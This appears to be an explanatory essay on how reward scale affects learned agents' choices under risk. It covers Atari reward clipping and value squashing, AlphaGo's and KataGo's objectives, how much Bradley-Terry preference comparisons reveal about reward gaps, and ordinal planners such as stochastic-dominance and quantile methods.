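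Some of the differences in the table have causes other than the change of objective. In Star Gunner, the Pop-Art agent scored less than random play, even though its rewards were the game's real points. It probably failed to learn the game. The clipped agent also limited the size of its prediction errors as well as its rewards, so the scores measure the combined effect of several changes. The clearest evidence that the objective itself mattered is how the agents behaved in Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot.

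Later work found the same mix of benefits and drawbacks. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports a significantly higher mean score with clipping than with other ways of handling reward scale. It attributes this to the design of many Atari games, in which a player does well by collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. There is no reason to expect this of other tasks.

Normalisation matters more when a single network has to learn all the games at once. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), an agent with Pop-Art reached a median of 110% of human performance across the 57 games with clipped rewards and 101% with the real rewards. A similar agent without Pop-Art reached barely 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with the real ones. So Pop-Art's affine change made it possible to learn from the real rewards.

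### Squashing the values instead of the rewards

Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards alone and compressed the value estimates instead. DQN estimates an action's value, which is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as possible. It learns by moving each estimate towards a target, the reward r plus the discounted value of the best next action. In the modified version, the network stores h(z) instead of the value z, where

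h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

Here sign(z) is 1 for positive values and −1 for negative ones. A value of 1 becomes 0.42, 100 becomes 10.05 and 10,000 becomes 199. To compute a target, the algorithm converts the stored value of the best next action back to ordinary points, discounts it, adds the reward and squashes the total:

target = h(r + γ × h⁻¹(stored value of the best next action)).

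The smaller targets stabilise learning because they vary less, and highly variable targets can make a network's estimates diverge. The last term of h, 0.01z, ensures that converting a stored value back to points magnifies an error at most 100 times. Without this term, the curve would keep getting flatter, so a small error in a large stored value could become an enormous error in points.

The algorithm adds rewards in ordinary points, so it avoids the problem with taking the square root of each step's reward. In a deterministic game, squashing and unsquashing cancel exactly, and the stored values settle at h applied to the true optimal values. Because h is increasing, the best action still has the highest stored value. Pohlen and colleagues prove this for any strictly increasing h. The proof also covers games with chance if h only multiplies by a positive constant.

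For other functions, the guarantee can fail when outcomes are random, because the network learns the average of the squashed targets rather than the squashed value of their average. Suppose an action has a 3% chance of earning 100 points and otherwise earns nothing. It is worth 3 points on average, so it is better than a guaranteed 1 point. But its average squashed value is 0.03 × 10.05 = 0.30, while the guaranteed point has a squashed value of 0.42. The agent therefore takes the guaranteed point, as if the gamble were worth only 0.68 points.

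With squashing, the gamble and the sure point are equally good when the gamble has a 4.2% chance of success, compared with 1% on the real score and 100% with clipping. Squashing therefore distorts this choice far less than clipping does, but it still makes the agent wrongly take the sure point when the chance is between 1% and 4.2%. Because h is concave for positive values and convex for negative ones, it makes an agent too cautious about gains and too willing to gamble over losses.

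Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the learned values may not match the squashed optimal values in games that involve chance. Their proof that the values still converge requires a discount factor below about 0.02. They used 0.999 in practice and left the question for future work.

Pohlen and colleagues' agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 Atari games. It also learned from human demonstrations and used another method to stabilise training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of squashing. They tested that effect separately on six games. With ordinary targets, training remained stable but the agent performed significantly worse. Replacing squashing with Pop-Art also gave worse results. They suggest this was because the demonstrations exposed the network to large rewards from the start, before Pop-Art's estimates had adapted. These experiments show that squashing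 helps an agent learn. They don't test whether squashing leads the agent to make bad choices in games with chance, since Atari games involve little of it.

DeepMind's later agent MuZero, which plans by searching with a learned model of the game, also uses the function. Its networks predict squashed rewards and values, and the program converts them back to ordinary units for the search. If an outcome depends on chance, converting an average of squashed values back still gives the wrong expected value.

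### Winning by half a point

In Go, the player with more points at the end wins. The player who moves second usually receives 7.5 points as compensation, and the half point rules out a draw. A program can try to maximise its chance of winning or its expected margin, and the best move can depend on which it maximises.

Suppose a safe move wins by half a point 99% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. An ambitious move wins by 20 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 5. The safe move is more likely to win, but its expected margin is only 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.49 points, compared with 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5 points for the ambitious move.

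DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go, would prefer a safe move that wins narrowly to a risky one that could win by more. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, gave it a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every step before the end. With a probability p of winning, the expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the move with the highest expected reward is the one most likely to win. This scale is right for a player who only wants to win, but it is an extreme form of clipping, because a win by half a point counts the same as a win by 50.

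This objective can shrink AlphaGo's lead because the program will give up points to make a win more likely. It can also shrink the lead when several moves are all certain to win, because it doesn't favor the one that wins by the most points.

AlphaGo's public matches seem to fit this description. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) reports that DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis said at the press conference that AlphaGo tries to maximise its probability of winning rather than the size of its lead.

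A year earlier, AlphaGo had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Fan Hui, a European champion who had also lost to AlphaGo, wrote a commentary using the program's estimates. In *Challenge Match*, he describes how AlphaGo let a group of its stones die early in the fifth game, which looked like a serious blunder. Its estimated chance of winning barely moved, and nine moves later it was above 70%. By move 144 the estimate was 92%, although the lead was small. Fan also notes that the dead stones were useful later, so it isn't clear that AlphaGo gave up much by losing them.

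In the fourth game, which Lee won, Kierulf notes in *Wishful Thinking* that AlphaGo began to make threats that Lee could easily refute, and that it lost points on some of them. The same objective may explain why AlphaGo played this way when it was behind. A program that maximises its chance of winning treats a 20-point loss the same as a 2-point loss, so it can rate a threat that works only if the opponent blunders as its best move.

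These accounts are anecdotal, and none compares AlphaGo with an otherwise identical program that maximised its margin of victory. A close game between strong players can end in a half-point win whatever their objectives are. AlphaGo's design determines its objective, but the objective's effect on any particular move is a matter of interpretation.

Go players also questioned whether the policy was wise. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a forum discussion from March 2016, Bill Spight argued that a smaller lead leaves less room for a later mistake. Another player replied that the program's estimate of its winning chances already includes that risk, and Spight answered that the estimate can be wrong. His objection is a good one because a program that overestimates its chances may need the extra points, even though a program with perfect estimates would lose nothing by letting its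 lead shrink.

### KataGo's compromise

KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go by playing against itself, assigns value to both winning and points. Wu (2019) says in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that he added points to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which one side starts with an advantage.

If x is the final margin, KataGo's utility is

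u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is AlphaGo's reward. In the second, c sets the weight of the score, b is the width of the board (19 for a full-sized board), and x₀ is the centre of the curve. Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the final margin that its network predicts for the current position.

The curve is steepest at its centre and flattens on both sides. With c = 0.4 and the centre at zero, the first point of lead adds about 0.013 to the utility, while the 51st adds an eighth as much. Wu chose this shape so that the program would gain likely points near the expected result without pursuing large but improbable gains. Because x₀ moves with the predicted margin, an extra point still matters when KataGo is far ahead or behind.

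KataGo's network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the final margin. The program applies the score utility curve across that range of margins and then averages the results. Applying the curve only to the mean would ignore how uncertain the score is.

In the main training run, Wu set c to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. Even this small change can reverse a choice between moves, although it keeps the final margins in the same order. The table applies each objective to the two moves from the earlier example.

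| Objective | Safe move | Ambitious move | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.99 | 0.90 | Safe |
| Expected margin | 0.49 | 17.5 | Ambitious |
| KataGo's utility, c = 0.5, x₀ = 0 | 0.988 | 1.024 | Ambitious |
| KataGo's utility, c = 0.4, x₀ = 0 | 0.987 | 0.979 | Safe |
| KataGo's utility, c = 0.4, x₀ = 10 | 0.862 | 0.894 | Ambitious |

With the curve centred on zero, the choice switches when c is about 0.42. If the program expects to win by 10 points, the choice switches when c is about 0.34.

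Wu's experiments don't show whether valuing points made KataGo stronger or weaker. In one, he stopped training the network to predict the score and the final owner of each point on the board. After about two days of training, this version's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 1,139 instead of 1,329. But predicting the score gives the network more detailed feedback on its mistakes, which can help it learn even if the program's objective ignores the margin of victory. KataGo did become very strong with the mixed objective. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described it as the strongest publicly available Go program at that time.

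## What do comparisons reveal about strength of preference?

A labeller who sometimes picks the worse of two replies can reveal more about the distance between them than one who never makes a mistake. (A labeller is whoever makes the comparisons, whether a person or another model.) Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that the labeller picks the better reply:

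gap = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of comparisons that the better reply wins. The gap is 1.10 when that share is 75% and 4.60 when it is 99%. When the labeller never errs, the better reply wins 100% of the time whether it is far better or barely better, so we learn only the order.

We can even calculate a break-even probability from a labeller's occasional mistakes. Suppose the labeller picks the middle outcome over the worst 75% of the time, and the best over the middle 90% of the time. The reward gaps are 1.10 and 2.20, so the middle outcome lies a third of the way up the scale and its break-even probability is 1/3, although nobody has asked the labeller about a gamble. We can also test the model by checking whether the best outcome beats the worst in 96.4% of comparisons, as it should if the gap between them is 3.30.

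This works only if mistakes become rarer at the right rate as the gap grows. If distraction makes a labeller choose wrongly in one comparison out of ten, whatever the outcomes are, they pick the better one 90% of the time in all three pairs. Every gap then comes out at 2.20, even if the real distances differ.

### What each kind of answer determines

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of a reward function different kinds of answers would determine with unlimited data. In the table, errors in noisy comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, while noiseless comparisons always favour the higher return. The last column shows whether the answers are enough to rank all policies correctly in the same environment when its outcomes depend on chance. None of the kinds of answers in the table determine the rewards for steps that can never occur.

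| What the labeller does | What else remains open | Enough under chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Nothing | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of behaviour | Potential shaping, with equal potentials in all starting states | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of stretches of any length | Positive scaling at least; in some environments, any change that keeps the rewards' order and leaves zero at zero | Not in general |
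| Noiseless comparisons of whole courses | Positive scaling and the same shaping at least | Not in general |
| Choices between lotteries over whole courses | Positive scaling and the same shaping | Yes |

The comparisons in the first row leave so little ambiguity about the reward because the labeller can compare a single step with an empty segment, whose return is 0. If the labeller picks the step 88% of the time, its reward is 2, and if they pick it 12% of the time, its reward is −2. Comparisons between complete trajectories have no such zero reference, but the reward shaping they leave undetermined doesn't change how policies rank.

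Unlike choices between lotteries, noisy comparisons seem to determine even the multiplier, but only because the theorems treat the labeller's consistency as known. Skalse and colleagues also warn that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of mistakes would not reveal distances.

### A gamble that perfect comparisons leave open

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a small example in which noiseless comparisons can lead a planner to the wrong action. A safe action gives a reward of 0. A risky action gives either r or −10 with equal probability, so its expected reward is (r − 10)/2. If r is 11, the expected reward is 0.5 and the planner should take the risky action. If r is 9, the expected reward is −0.5 and the planner should take the safe one.

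Now suppose a labeller compares the three possible results without making mistakes. The labeller prefers a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss, whether r is 11 or 9. Both reward functions therefore fit the data perfectly, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help tell them apart. To break even, the risky action needs a 47.6% chance of winning if r is 11 and a 52.6% chance if r is 9. The real chance is 50%, so expected-value planning chooses the risky action if r is 11 and the safe one if r is 9.

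Noise in the labeller's choices helps reveal the size of r only if there is neither too little nor too much of it. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of this size would wrongly pick the safe result over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if r is 11, and once in 8,100 if r is 9. A developer would need tens of thousands of comparisons to see the difference. If we divide all the rewards by ten, the labeller picks the win 75.0% of the time if r was originally 11 and 71.1% if it was 9, so several hundred comparisons would be enough. If we divide them by a thousand, both rates would be so close to 50% that the developer would again need an enormous number.

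Noiseless comparisons can also mislead a planner when outcomes are deterministic, because returns are sums of rewards. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent can finish its task in one step or in two. Suppose finishing in one step gives a reward of −10. The two-step route is better if each of its steps gives −4 and worse if each gives −6, but a labeller who compares single steps gives the same answers in both cases.

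### Constants and discounting

Knox and colleagues show that comparing longer stretches instead of single steps doesn't fix the zero of the reward scale if both stretches have the same length, because adding a constant to every reward changes both returns by the same amount. The zero matters in tasks that can end early, where it can determine whether the planner hurries or delays. In their experiments with grid tasks of this kind, a model that judged stretches by total reward did catastrophically badly unless the researchers fixed the zero another way. Skalse and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem because it assumes labellers can compare stretches of different lengths.

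Comparisons of single steps also provide no information about how much to discount later rewards, because a single step has no later rewards. Knox and colleagues point out that language-model training typically treats a whole reply as one step. A developer who wants to use a reward model trained this way to plan a long conversation must get the discount factor from another source.

### Judging decisions instead of results

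Knox and colleagues doubt that people simply add up the rewards they see. They describe two short scenes. In one, a fast car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a fast car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first scene has the higher total reward because the scrape lowers the reward of the second. But most people would probably prefer the second, because the driver did the right thing.

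Their alternative model measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available. The shortfall of an action is

V(s) − Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the highest expected return available in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The model adds up the shortfalls over a stretch and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals, so that the labeller tends to pick the stretch with the smaller one. (Knox and colleagues call this total the regret of a stretch.)

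In the gamble with r = 11, the risky action has a shortfall of 0 whether it wins or loses, and the safe action has a shortfall of 0.5, so the labeller prefers the risky action even when it loses. With r = 9, the labeller prefers the safe action even when the risky one wins. The labeller now answers differently in the two cases, so a developer can tell which action is better. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always determine which policies are optimal, with or without noise.

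Noiseless comparisons, however, don't determine the distances. A labeller who judges decisions gives the same answers when r is 11 as when it is 20. If the chance of winning later falls to 40%, the risky action is worth −1.6 with r at 11 and 2 with r at 20, and the old answers don't show which value of r is right. They record only which action the labeller preferred after weighing the possible gain against the possible loss at the original odds.

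The model also assumes that labellers recognise the best decision when they see it, which is less likely when they know little about the subject. Knox and colleagues tested the model on people recruited online, who compared short stretches of a delivery game. The model predicted their choices better than adding up rewards did, and it led to better policies. But the game involved no chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether people prefer a sensible bet that lost over a foolish one that won. Knox and colleagues suspect people can judge either the bet or its result, depending on their training and how the developer asks the question.

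### Strength or consistency?

A labeller who picks one reply 90% of the time may think it is much better, or may think it is slightly better and choose very carefully. To allow for this, researchers often divide the gap by a temperature T:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / T)).

A higher temperature T makes choices less consistent. The usual Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which T is 1, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every reward gap, so a labeller who was right 90% of the time would now be right 75% of the time. Preference rates therefore determine only the gap divided by T. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise finds that label accuracy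 rises by the same amount whether labellers become more consistent or the replies vary more in quality.

A developer can fix the reward's scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which models a reward as a weighted sum of several parts, requires the weights to add up to 1 and then estimates the temperature from the choices. This gives the reward a unit, but the unit doesn't measure how much anyone cares. If the temperature is the same for every comparison, it only multiplies the reward gaps by a positive constant, so the ambiguity in scale does little harm unless the planner combines the reward with numbers on another scale.

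Differences in consistency between labellers do more damage. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to say which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. For the same difference in accuracy between the bars, the log odds of a correct answer were 2.70 for the most consistent person and 0.45 for the least consistent, a sixfold difference. Suppose these two people labelled data for a planner, with the first comparing the best outcome with the middle one and the second comparing the middle one with the worst. If both real gaps were 1, the planner should give up a certain middle outcome for a gamble between the best and the worst only when the chance of the best is above 50%. The fitted gaps would be 2.70 and 0.45, so the planner would accept the gamble at any chance above about 14%. People's consistency may vary more or less when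 they judge replies, which is a harder task than judging angles.

Consistency can also vary from one pair to the next. Almost everyone offered $1,000 or $1,001 takes the extra dollar, so the Bradley-Terry model infers a large gap from a trivial difference. Missing a large gap is more dangerous. If one of two medical answers contains a serious but subtle error, hurried labellers may split evenly between them, and the model scores the answers as equally good. Xing points out that an even split can mean that two replies are close in value or that the difference between them is hard to see.

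Such variation can even make a reward model rank replies in the wrong order when the majority of labellers is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three replies, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time because B's advantage over C is easy to see. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because its large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

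More data of the same kind can't solve this. Xing proves that if the temperature can differ freely between pairs, any rewards that rank the replies as the majority does can fit the preference rates exactly. In the earlier gamble, a labeller who picks the win over the safe result 75% of the time might see a gap of 11 at a temperature of 10, or a gap of 9 at a temperature of 8.2. We then learn only the order from the labeller's choices, as we would if the labeller never erred.

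We can partly test the Bradley-Terry model by checking whether the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero, as they should for any longer loop too. Xing checked this on 15,001 votes covering 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The sums differed from zero by more than sampling error would explain (p = 0.008), so no single score per model can account for the votes. The misfit was small, however, and the result fell just short of significance when ties counted as half a win for each side. The misfit might also come from combining voters with different tastes or prompts of different kinds. The test also can't detect whether the gaps between scores measure how visible a difference is instead of how much it matters, because the log odds can sum to zero in either case.

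### Distances from one label per pair

Measuring a preference rate requires many comparisons of the same two replies, but training data often contains only one label for each pair. If a reply wins its only comparison, its observed preference rate is 100%. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the Bradley-Terry model can match this rate only with an infinite gap between the two replies' scores. The problem can persist with more labels. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, for a fixed list of items, the model determines the gaps only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If one item has never lost, raising its score always improves the fit.

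In the tilted-bar experiment, Xing estimates that one answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Asking labellers how strong their preference is, or timing their answers, can supply some of the missing information.

Reward models learn finite score gaps even when each pair has only one label, because a neural network gives similar scores to similar replies. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ mainly in whether one reply cites a source, and labellers pick the reply with the source in 750 of them. If the network treats these pairs as alike, it learns a gap of about 1.10 for citing a source. It would learn the same gap whether the labels came from 1,000 people who all slightly prefer a source, or from 750 who strongly prefer one and 250 who strongly dislike them.

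The distances between scores also depend on how the developer chooses the pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley-Terry model can represent the preference rates in a dataset if and only if the same rates could come from drawing winners and losers independently from two separate collections. A reply's score is then the natural logarithm of its frequency among the winners divided by its frequency among the losers, so a reply that is three times as common among the winners scores 1.10. If no such collections exist, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Changing which pairs appear can then change the distances, even if nobody's preferences change.

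One common way to build pairs is to sample N replies from a language model, ask a judge to pick the best, and pair it with another reply. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, consider a judge who never errs. They start with the case in which the rejected reply is a separate random sample. If F is the share of the language model's replies that are no better than a given reply, and no single reply is common, their formula for the reply's fitted reward simplifies to

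(N − 1) × log F + constant.

The fitted reward orders the replies correctly, but it depends on a reply's true value only through its rank. For replies at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the lower gap in reward is proportional to log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 and the upper gap to log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. A gamble between the best and worst of these replies therefore matches the middle one in expected reward when the chance of the best is 73%, whatever N is. If the developer instead pairs the winner with the worst reply from a separate batch of N, the fitted reward becomes (N − 1) × log(F/(1 − F)), the two gaps are equal, and the break-even probability falls to 50%. A planner with a 60% chance of the best reply would refuse the gamble under the first reward model and accept it under the second, although both models learned from the same perfect judge.

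In practice, the rejected reply usually comes from the same batch as the winner. The better reply then wins every comparison between the two, so the model can always improve its fit by widening the gaps between rewards. The paper shows that if something limits the size of the rewards, the fitted gaps approach those of the two simpler cases as N grows.

### Random errors shrink the largest gaps

In their work on learning from demonstrations, Skalse and Abate ask whether a slight error in a model of human behaviour leads to a slight error in the inferred reward or a large one. With comparisons, it depends on the size of the gap. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model but occasionally click the wrong button. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe this with a flip probability ε. If the true preference rate is p, the rate in the data is

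(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p).

The table shows what happens when 2% of labels flip at random.

| True preference rate | True gap | Rate in the data | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 74.0% | 1.05 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 88.4% | 2.03 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 97.0% | 3.49 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 97.9% | 3.84 |

The smallest gap barely changes, while the largest shrinks by almost half. The rate in the data can't exceed 98% however large the true gap is, so the fitted gap can't exceed 3.89. An outcome that labellers would reject 99.9% of the time therefore gets almost the same fitted gap as one they would reject 99.9999% of the time.

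This compression can make a planner take too much risk when the worst outcome is a disaster. Suppose the best outcome beats the middle one 75% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 99.9% of the time. The middle outcome's true break-even probability is 6.91/(6.91 + 1.10), or 86%. If labellers compare only these two pairs and 2% of the labels flip, the estimated break-even probability falls to 3.84/(3.84 + 1.05), or 79%. A planner using that estimate will accept an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, when it should take the middle outcome for certain. If the large gap is between the best and middle outcomes instead, the same errors make the planner too cautious.

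A developer who knows the flip rate can build it into the formula and recover the true gaps, but a small error in the flip rate can make the result badly wrong. For the 97.9% rate in the last row, assuming a flip rate of 2% recovers the true gap of 6.91, while assuming 1% gives 4.48. Assuming 2.1% gives no finite gap, because the data would then contain fewer errors than random flips alone should produce.

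Xu and colleagues also argue that flip rates differ between pairs, since labellers make more mistakes when replies are long or hard to read. Their method estimates a flip rate for each pair from the replies' length, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the model's estimate of the gap. They designed it to make training more robust to wrong labels, and rough estimates may be enough for that. But recovering a gap as large as 6.91 would require flip-rate estimates accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

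## When is a ranking of outcomes enough?

A program that must send one of five finished replies to a prompt only has to identify the best one. How much better it is doesn't matter, so any order-preserving transformation of the scores leads to the same choice. In general, a ranking is enough if it covers the options the planner chooses between. Problems arise when people rank outcomes but the planner must choose between gambles over those outcomes, or between sums of rewards.

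### Picking one finished reply

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* uses this fact to argue for simpler reward models. It claims that a learned reward r̂ is good enough for choosing replies if it puts any two replies, A and B, in the same order as the true reward r:

(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0.

The paper calls this property order consistency. A reward model can have it and still predict preference rates badly, just as an overconfident classifier can still be accurate. Developers could therefore replace the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier trained to distinguish replies that won their comparison from replies that lost. The classifier's score reflects a reply's chance of beating a random rival, which voting theorists call its Borda score.

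The paper also proves that a model that agrees with nearly all the labels will order most pairs correctly. But to guarantee the correct order for even three quarters of pairs, the theorem requires the model to agree with about 99.6% of the labels, which is impossible if labellers often contradict one another.

The claim that a ranking is enough covers two settings: sampling several replies and keeping the best, and the contextual bandit, in which a system sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward.

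A ranking is enough even when outcomes are uncertain, provided it already takes the uncertainty into account. Suppose a labeller weighs the possible cure against the possible harm and ranks bold medical advice below cautious advice. The planner can then choose the cautious advice without averaging over outcomes. If the labeller had ranked only the results (cure, no change, harm), the planner would have to do the averaging itself, and it would need to know how much better a cure is than no change, and how much better no change is than harm.

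Trade-offs between prompts also depend on how much better one reply is than another. One network answers every prompt, so an update that improves some replies can make others worse. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and people have ranked four possible replies across both. One version of the model gives the first and fourth replies in the ranking, and another gives the second and third. Two sets of utilities from an example in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 2013) fit this ranking. With utilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the first version averages 0.6 and the second 0.5. With 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the averages are 0.4 and 0.5, so the second version is better. Asking labellers to compare replies to different prompts, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* suggests, would reveal the ranking but not which set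 of utilities is right. Whitfill and Slocum have proved a general theorem about such trade-offs.

Adding up rewards causes the same difficulty even when nothing is left to chance, as in the earlier choice of earning either 9 and 0 or 4 and 4. A program that scores each step of a proof and adds up the scores needs more than a ranking of steps, although a ranking of whole proofs would be enough to pick the best proof.

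### Lotteries that win on every scale

Some lotteries are better than others however far apart the outcomes are in value. Suppose lottery A gives the best outcome with probability 50%, the middle one with probability 30% and the worst with probability 20%, while lottery B gives them with probabilities 30%, 40% and 30%. A is better because it has a higher chance of reaching at least the middle outcome (80% against 70%) and of reaching the best (50% against 30%).

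Lottery A first-order stochastically dominates lottery B if, for every level of worth, A is at least as likely as B to reach or exceed that level, and more likely to do so for at least one level.

To see why dominance makes the distances irrelevant, think of an outcome's utility as a staircase. Every lottery gets the utility of the worst outcome, then adds the step up to the middle outcome if it reaches that far, and then the step up to the best. The expected utility is therefore

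u(worst) + (u(middle) − u(worst)) × P(at least middle) + (u(best) − u(middle)) × P(best).

A monotone transformation changes the gaps between successive utilities but keeps them positive. If A is at least as likely as B to produce each outcome or a better one, and more likely in at least one case, A has the higher expected utility on every scale that preserves the ranking. With utilities of 0, 40 and 100, for example, the gaps are 40 and 60, so A's expected utility is 40 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.5 = 62 and B's is 40 × 0.7 + 60 × 0.3 = 46. The same argument works for any number of outcomes.

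The converse also holds. If B is more likely than A to yield a given outcome or a better one, we can make the utility gap just below that outcome large enough to outweigh all the other gaps, and B then has the higher expected utility. So one lottery has higher expected utility than another under every monotone transformation exactly when it dominates the other.

Dominance can't decide between the middle outcome for certain and an even gamble between the best and the worst, because the sure outcome gives a higher chance of at least the middle outcome while the gamble gives a higher chance of the best. The ranking doesn't rule out taking even a gamble with only a 5% chance of the best outcome. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 1,000, that gamble has an expected utility of 50, compared with 1 for the sure outcome. Dominance therefore never settles a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble that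 could turn out better or worse.

A developer who knows something about the shape of the error can settle more choices. If the learned scale is a concave distortion of the true one, it compresses the gaps between high values more than those between low values. The developer can then compare options A and B using second-order stochastic dominance. This test replaces every value above a chosen cap with the cap itself, then averages the results. A dominates B if its capped average is at least as high as B's for every cap and higher for at least one. In that case, no concave distortion can make B look better than A, because any increasing concave function of finitely many values is a constant plus positive multiples of such capped values.

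For example, a sure 40 second-order dominates a 30% chance of 100. The averages are 40 and 30 with a cap of 100, and 40 and 12 with a cap of 40. The sure outcome also has the higher average under lower caps. Taking square roots keeps this order (6.32 against 3), but squaring, which is convex, reverses it (1,600 against 3,000).

In practice the developer sees the learned scale and has to infer the true one. Undoing a concave distortion is a convex change, which can only raise the value of a gamble relative to a sure outcome. So if a planner using a concavely distorted reward accepts a gamble over a sure outcome, that choice is also correct on the true scale, but if it refuses the gamble, it may be wrong, like the planner that turned down the even gamble after the square-root change.

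### Planners that give up the average

A ranking of outcomes is also enough if the planner maximises something other than expected value. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied two such rules. One chooses the option whose possible outcomes have the highest median or other chosen quantile. The other chooses the option most likely to exceed a fixed level. AlphaGo follows the second rule, because it maximises the chance of a margin above zero. A monotone transformation of the outcomes doesn't change either rule's choices, as long as the fixed level is transformed in the same way. A 1988 version with the same title adds that both rules respect a weak form of stochastic dominance.

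The 10% quantile of a lottery is the outcome at which the probabilities, added from worst to best, first reach 10%. Offered either the middle outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and the worst, a planner that maximises this quantile takes the gamble only if the chance of the worst is below 10%. Its break-even probability for the best outcome is therefore 90%, whether the middle outcome is nearly perfect or nearly worthless. For a planner that maximises the median, it is always 50%. The developer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but can use the same quantile for every set of outcomes.

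The planner also ignores bad outcomes that are rare enough. If it maximises the 10% quantile, it will accept a 9% chance of a catastrophe for a slight improvement in the other 91% of cases. A lower quantile gives more protection. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives axioms for the whole family of rules, from judging each option by its worst outcome to judging it by its best. In economics, *Dynamic Quantile Models* (2018) recommends quantiles because they are robust to fat tails, where extreme values are fairly common, but a planner shouldn't ignore extreme values that represent disasters.

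Planning over many steps takes more work. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) assumes only that someone can rank complete courses of behaviour. (Weng had earlier applied quantiles to ranked rewards instead.) The 2016 algorithm picks a course in the middle of the ranking and finds the policy most likely to produce a better one. This is an ordinary expected-value problem in which every better course counts as 1 and every other course as 0. If the probability is high enough, the algorithm repeats the step with a higher-ranked course, and otherwise with a lower-ranked one. Ten rounds are enough for a ranking with 1,000 levels. The resulting policy must depend on what has been achieved so far as well as on the current state.

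Gilbert and colleagues mostly measured computing time, on random problems with up to 2,250 states and on a model of a data centre where the task is to choose how many servers to switch on. In one other test, they compared a policy that maximised the 10% quantile with one that maximised the expected return. The expected-value policy had the higher average, but a low probability of a high return. All these tests used numerical rewards, so they don't show how well the method works with a ranking that people have supplied.

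A quantile planner may also have reason to abandon its own plan. In another example from Gilbert and colleagues, a safe action earns 1 and ends the task. A risky action has a 10% chance of earning 1 and returning the planner to the start; otherwise it loses 1 and ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9, and the planner maximises the 95% quantile of its total reward, so it plans for very good outcomes. Its best plan is to take the risky action once and then the safe one, which gives a quantile of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. But if the risky action succeeds, the planner is back at the start, where the same reasoning favours the risky action again. A planner that reconsiders at every step therefore never takes the safe action, and its quantile is 0.1, compared with 1 for taking the safe action immediately. Gilbert and colleagues avoid this by having the planner stick to its original plan.

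### Ordinal tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used, samples many continuations of each move and averages the results. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe how this can fail in a platform game. Jumping over a gap usually leads to progress but sometimes to death, while standing still always gives a mediocre result. A few deaths can pull the average for jumping below that for standing still, so the program never moves.

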